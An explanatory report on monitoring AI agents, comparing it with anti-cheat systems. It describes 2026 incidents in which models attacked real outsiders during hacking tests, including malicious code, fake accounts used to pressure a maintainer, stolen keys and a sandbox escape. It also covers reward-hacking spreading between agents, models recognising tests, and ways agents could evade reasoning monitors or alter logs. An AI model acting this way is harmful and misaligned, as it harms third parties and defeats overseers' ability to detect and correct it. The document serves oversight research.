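In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents mostly broke rules to finish their assigned tasks, whereas a game cheater wants to win and a lorry driver may want to get home. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight in the company's own cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent can get past a monitor without planning to deceive it.

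### What developers watch

An agent's actions leave a record of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the websites it contacted. Developers can also read the reasoning that most current models write between actions, whereas game companies have no comparable record of their players' reasoning. The written reasoning can leave out what actually led to an action, so it is useful but incomplete evidence.

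Anthropic monitors AI agents both as they act and afterwards. In Claude Code, its programming agent, classifiers can block dangerous actions that the agent takes on its own. Other monitors review records later, using the AI's written reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

Asking the user to approve each action worked less well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. It also reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have ruled out a year earlier.

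Testing before release cannot replace this monitoring. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review before it let more of its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. A 24-hour review is too short to cover many runs that last a day or more.

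Outsiders have had little chance to check these monitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. It has since given METR much wider access, including to staff and records, for a separate investigation of the company's 2026 incidents.

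### The July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The Institute was testing how well models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but some had started to act against real people and organisations.

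Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cyber safeguards that protect public models such as Fable 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had not told the models to avoid the internet. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

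In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the Institute found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic still judged the behaviour severe.

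The incident provides little evidence of how well monitoring the agents themselves would have worked. A general check on network traffic revealed the incident on the fourth day of testing, and the Institute added real-time monitoring of its agents only afterwards. It also searched about 40,000 older records for similar cases.

### Replaying the attack

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this explained the attack. They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from there in a simulation without internet access.

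With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked or prepared to attack in every replay, including all 25 with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked or prepared to attack in only three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but telling the model not to attack clearly worked much better than telling it about the harm.

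The study therefore gives a reason to distrust a monitor that simply asks an agent whether its plan is acceptable. Monitors that search the written reasoning for signs of concern would also have trouble, because only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

### Newer models and remarks about being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an outside party was a tempting target.

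| Model | Runs | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in other runs for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
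| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited the rules or the harm. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore have gone ahead.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is hard to interpret, because they also mentioned much more often that their conduct might be being tested. This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may just be better at recognising tests, as Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because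 adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a test kept out of the training.

Results also vary greatly between tests. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in the table. Anthropic's task had no solution within the rules, which may explain much of the difference. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

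A model's remark that it is in a simulation is weak evidence. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated in its reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that such remarks appeared in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has called the test a simulation.

### Which monitors would have caught it

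Anthropic's own incidents provide better evidence about monitors. In July, the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

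Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught these three incidents:

- Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
- Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three.
- The classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two.
- New monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others.

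The reasoning monitor missed the most serious incident because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had written.

Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran this check, so the results may overstate how well monitors work if it had built or changed them in response. Fable 5's classifiers were successful, but they don't help much with tests of this kind, which measure how well a model hacks. The classifiers block hacking in general, so testers have to switch them off. A monitor for such a test has to distinguish an attack on the permitted target from the same attack on somebody else.

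Searching old records for incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records from tests and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. To leave staff with no more than 100 false alarms, Claude could wrongly flag only one in 92,000 of these. The search found the same four incidents, which together involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

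### Agents that cheat in tests

Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, described how it was changing its practice after searching its records for cheating, such as agents looking up a challenge's answer online.

The rules were partly at fault. CAISI had not forbidden agents to look up solutions to one set of hacking challenges. For another set, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading and inspecting the software reasonable. It rewrote the instructions to state what was allowed and what would count as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false positives when AI models reviewed the records.

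CAISI also changed its reviews by starting with reviewers that flagged too much and having people check the flags and refine the criteria. It gave the reviewers the intended solutions and combined the verdicts of several models to reduce the effect of one model's occasional mistakes. Valve similarly combined several human verdicts before convicting a Counter-Strike player.

It also removed some opportunities to cheat. Programming tests now run entirely offline, while hacking tests let agents install software and visit only approved websites. This resembles withholding opponents' positions from a player's computer, because it keeps the information needed to cheat out of reach. The restrictions make the tests less realistic, since people who do this work normally use the internet.

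### One accepted cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

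When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, detecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves.

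Timing also mattered. When the record did not label the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The 94% figure should not be applied to agents in general, because about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model and the problems left them no honest way to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat in 84 cases, but it never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of companies may depend on the task.

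The habit was also less durable than it first appeared. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting afresh seems to remove much of the influence, and it is much easier to arrange for an agent than for a person.

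### What a developer can do that a game company cannot

A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can record everything the agent reads and writes. It can also repeat a case with one fact changed, as UK AISI and Anthropic did. Activision can replay a Call of Duty match to look for cheating, but it can't put the same player back into the same match with different information and see whether they cheat again.

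Such replays helped to explain the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the attack. The model could apparently interpret the evidence correctly, so its course of action or earlier reasoning seems to have biased its conclusions. Questioning also had limits, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

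Developers can also examine a model's internal calculations. In this case, those calculations gave weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote did not always match its internal state. This evidence is too uncertain to justify much on its own, but systems that monitor people have no access to evidence of this kind.

If a model proves unsafe, its developer can withdraw it everywhere it is hosted. Unlike a banned player, a withdrawn model cannot return under a new account. But withdrawal also takes the model away from every honest customer, and a successor with similar training may have the same fault.

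### Copies, training and deterrence

Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and they may share a failure. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks. If ten agents attack and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If every copy produces the same misleading line of reasoning, that chance may be as high as 5%. This resembles a class break, except that nobody has to distribute a tool. The risk is probably greater when the monitor is a copy of the same model, because it may accept the same bad argument.

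Training adds a kind of adaptation that happens without any cheat seller. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, so if a forbidden shortcut earns the reward and the monitor misses it, training makes the shortcut more common. Suppose that at first 98% of attempts are honest, 1% use an obvious cheat and 1% a subtle one. Honest attempts succeed half the time. Both cheats always complete the task, but the monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and those earn nothing. If each round makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average reward, then after $n$ rounds

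$$\frac{\text{subtle cheats}}{\text{honest attempts}} = \frac{1}{98}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^n.$$

After three rounds, cheating has risen from 2% to 5.6% of attempts, while the share of all attempts that the monitor flags has fallen from 1.05% to 0.56%, which could be mistaken for progress. After ten rounds, cheating would reach about 78% of attempts.

Real training is much more complicated, but Vaid cites a 2025 study in which models under strong training pressure kept cheating and hid their intent once a monitor of their reasoning affected the reward. Keeping the monitor out of the reward reduces the pressure to hide intent but doesn't remove it, because developers may still discard models or change the training when a monitor raises an alarm. Drivers similarly learned what Tesla's wheel sensor would accept, but each had to learn it separately, while every copy of a model starts with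 what training has taught it.

Bans and lawsuits work on people partly because people remember them and have something to lose. A model has no savings or reputation, and a new copy usually has no record of what happened to an earlier one. Information about penalties may still affect its behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. That line combined a correction with a punishment, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A developer can also retrain a model directly, which no court can do to a cheat seller. Legal penalties can still influence the developer.

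The evidence so far does not suggest that most agents are trying to undermine their developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants, and found no confirmed case. But the tests covered one kind of work, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

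### When an agent can reach its monitor

A company that owns the servers may still lack the strong position of server-side monitoring. An agent that can change its own logs, switch off the monitoring program or edit the test that grades its work has much the same advantage as a player who controls the computer on which anti-cheat runs. The company can still shut everything down, but it may not find out that it needs to.

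Being able to read the monitor's criteria is a smaller advantage, but it can be enough to evade the monitor. The agents in Vaid's experiments could see the faulty test, so they could write code to fit it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it also passes tests the agents cannot see.

Written reasoning has a different weakness, because the agent itself writes it. It can be false even when a developer stores it where the agent can't alter it, just as a signed tachograph record can be intact but false. Records of network traffic depend less on what the agent says about itself, and they revealed the July attack when UK AISI had no live monitor reading the agents' reasoning.

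The boundary between an agent and its monitor can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In April, UK AISI had reported that an agent in one of its own isolated environments had not broken out but, despite precautions, had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of the operators.

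Agents that maintain their developer's systems may be able to evade monitoring without breaking out of anything. If their work includes the servers that store logs or run monitors, they already have the access that a game cheater has to pay for. The developer can withhold that access, but then it loses the agents' help with some of the developer's most valuable work.
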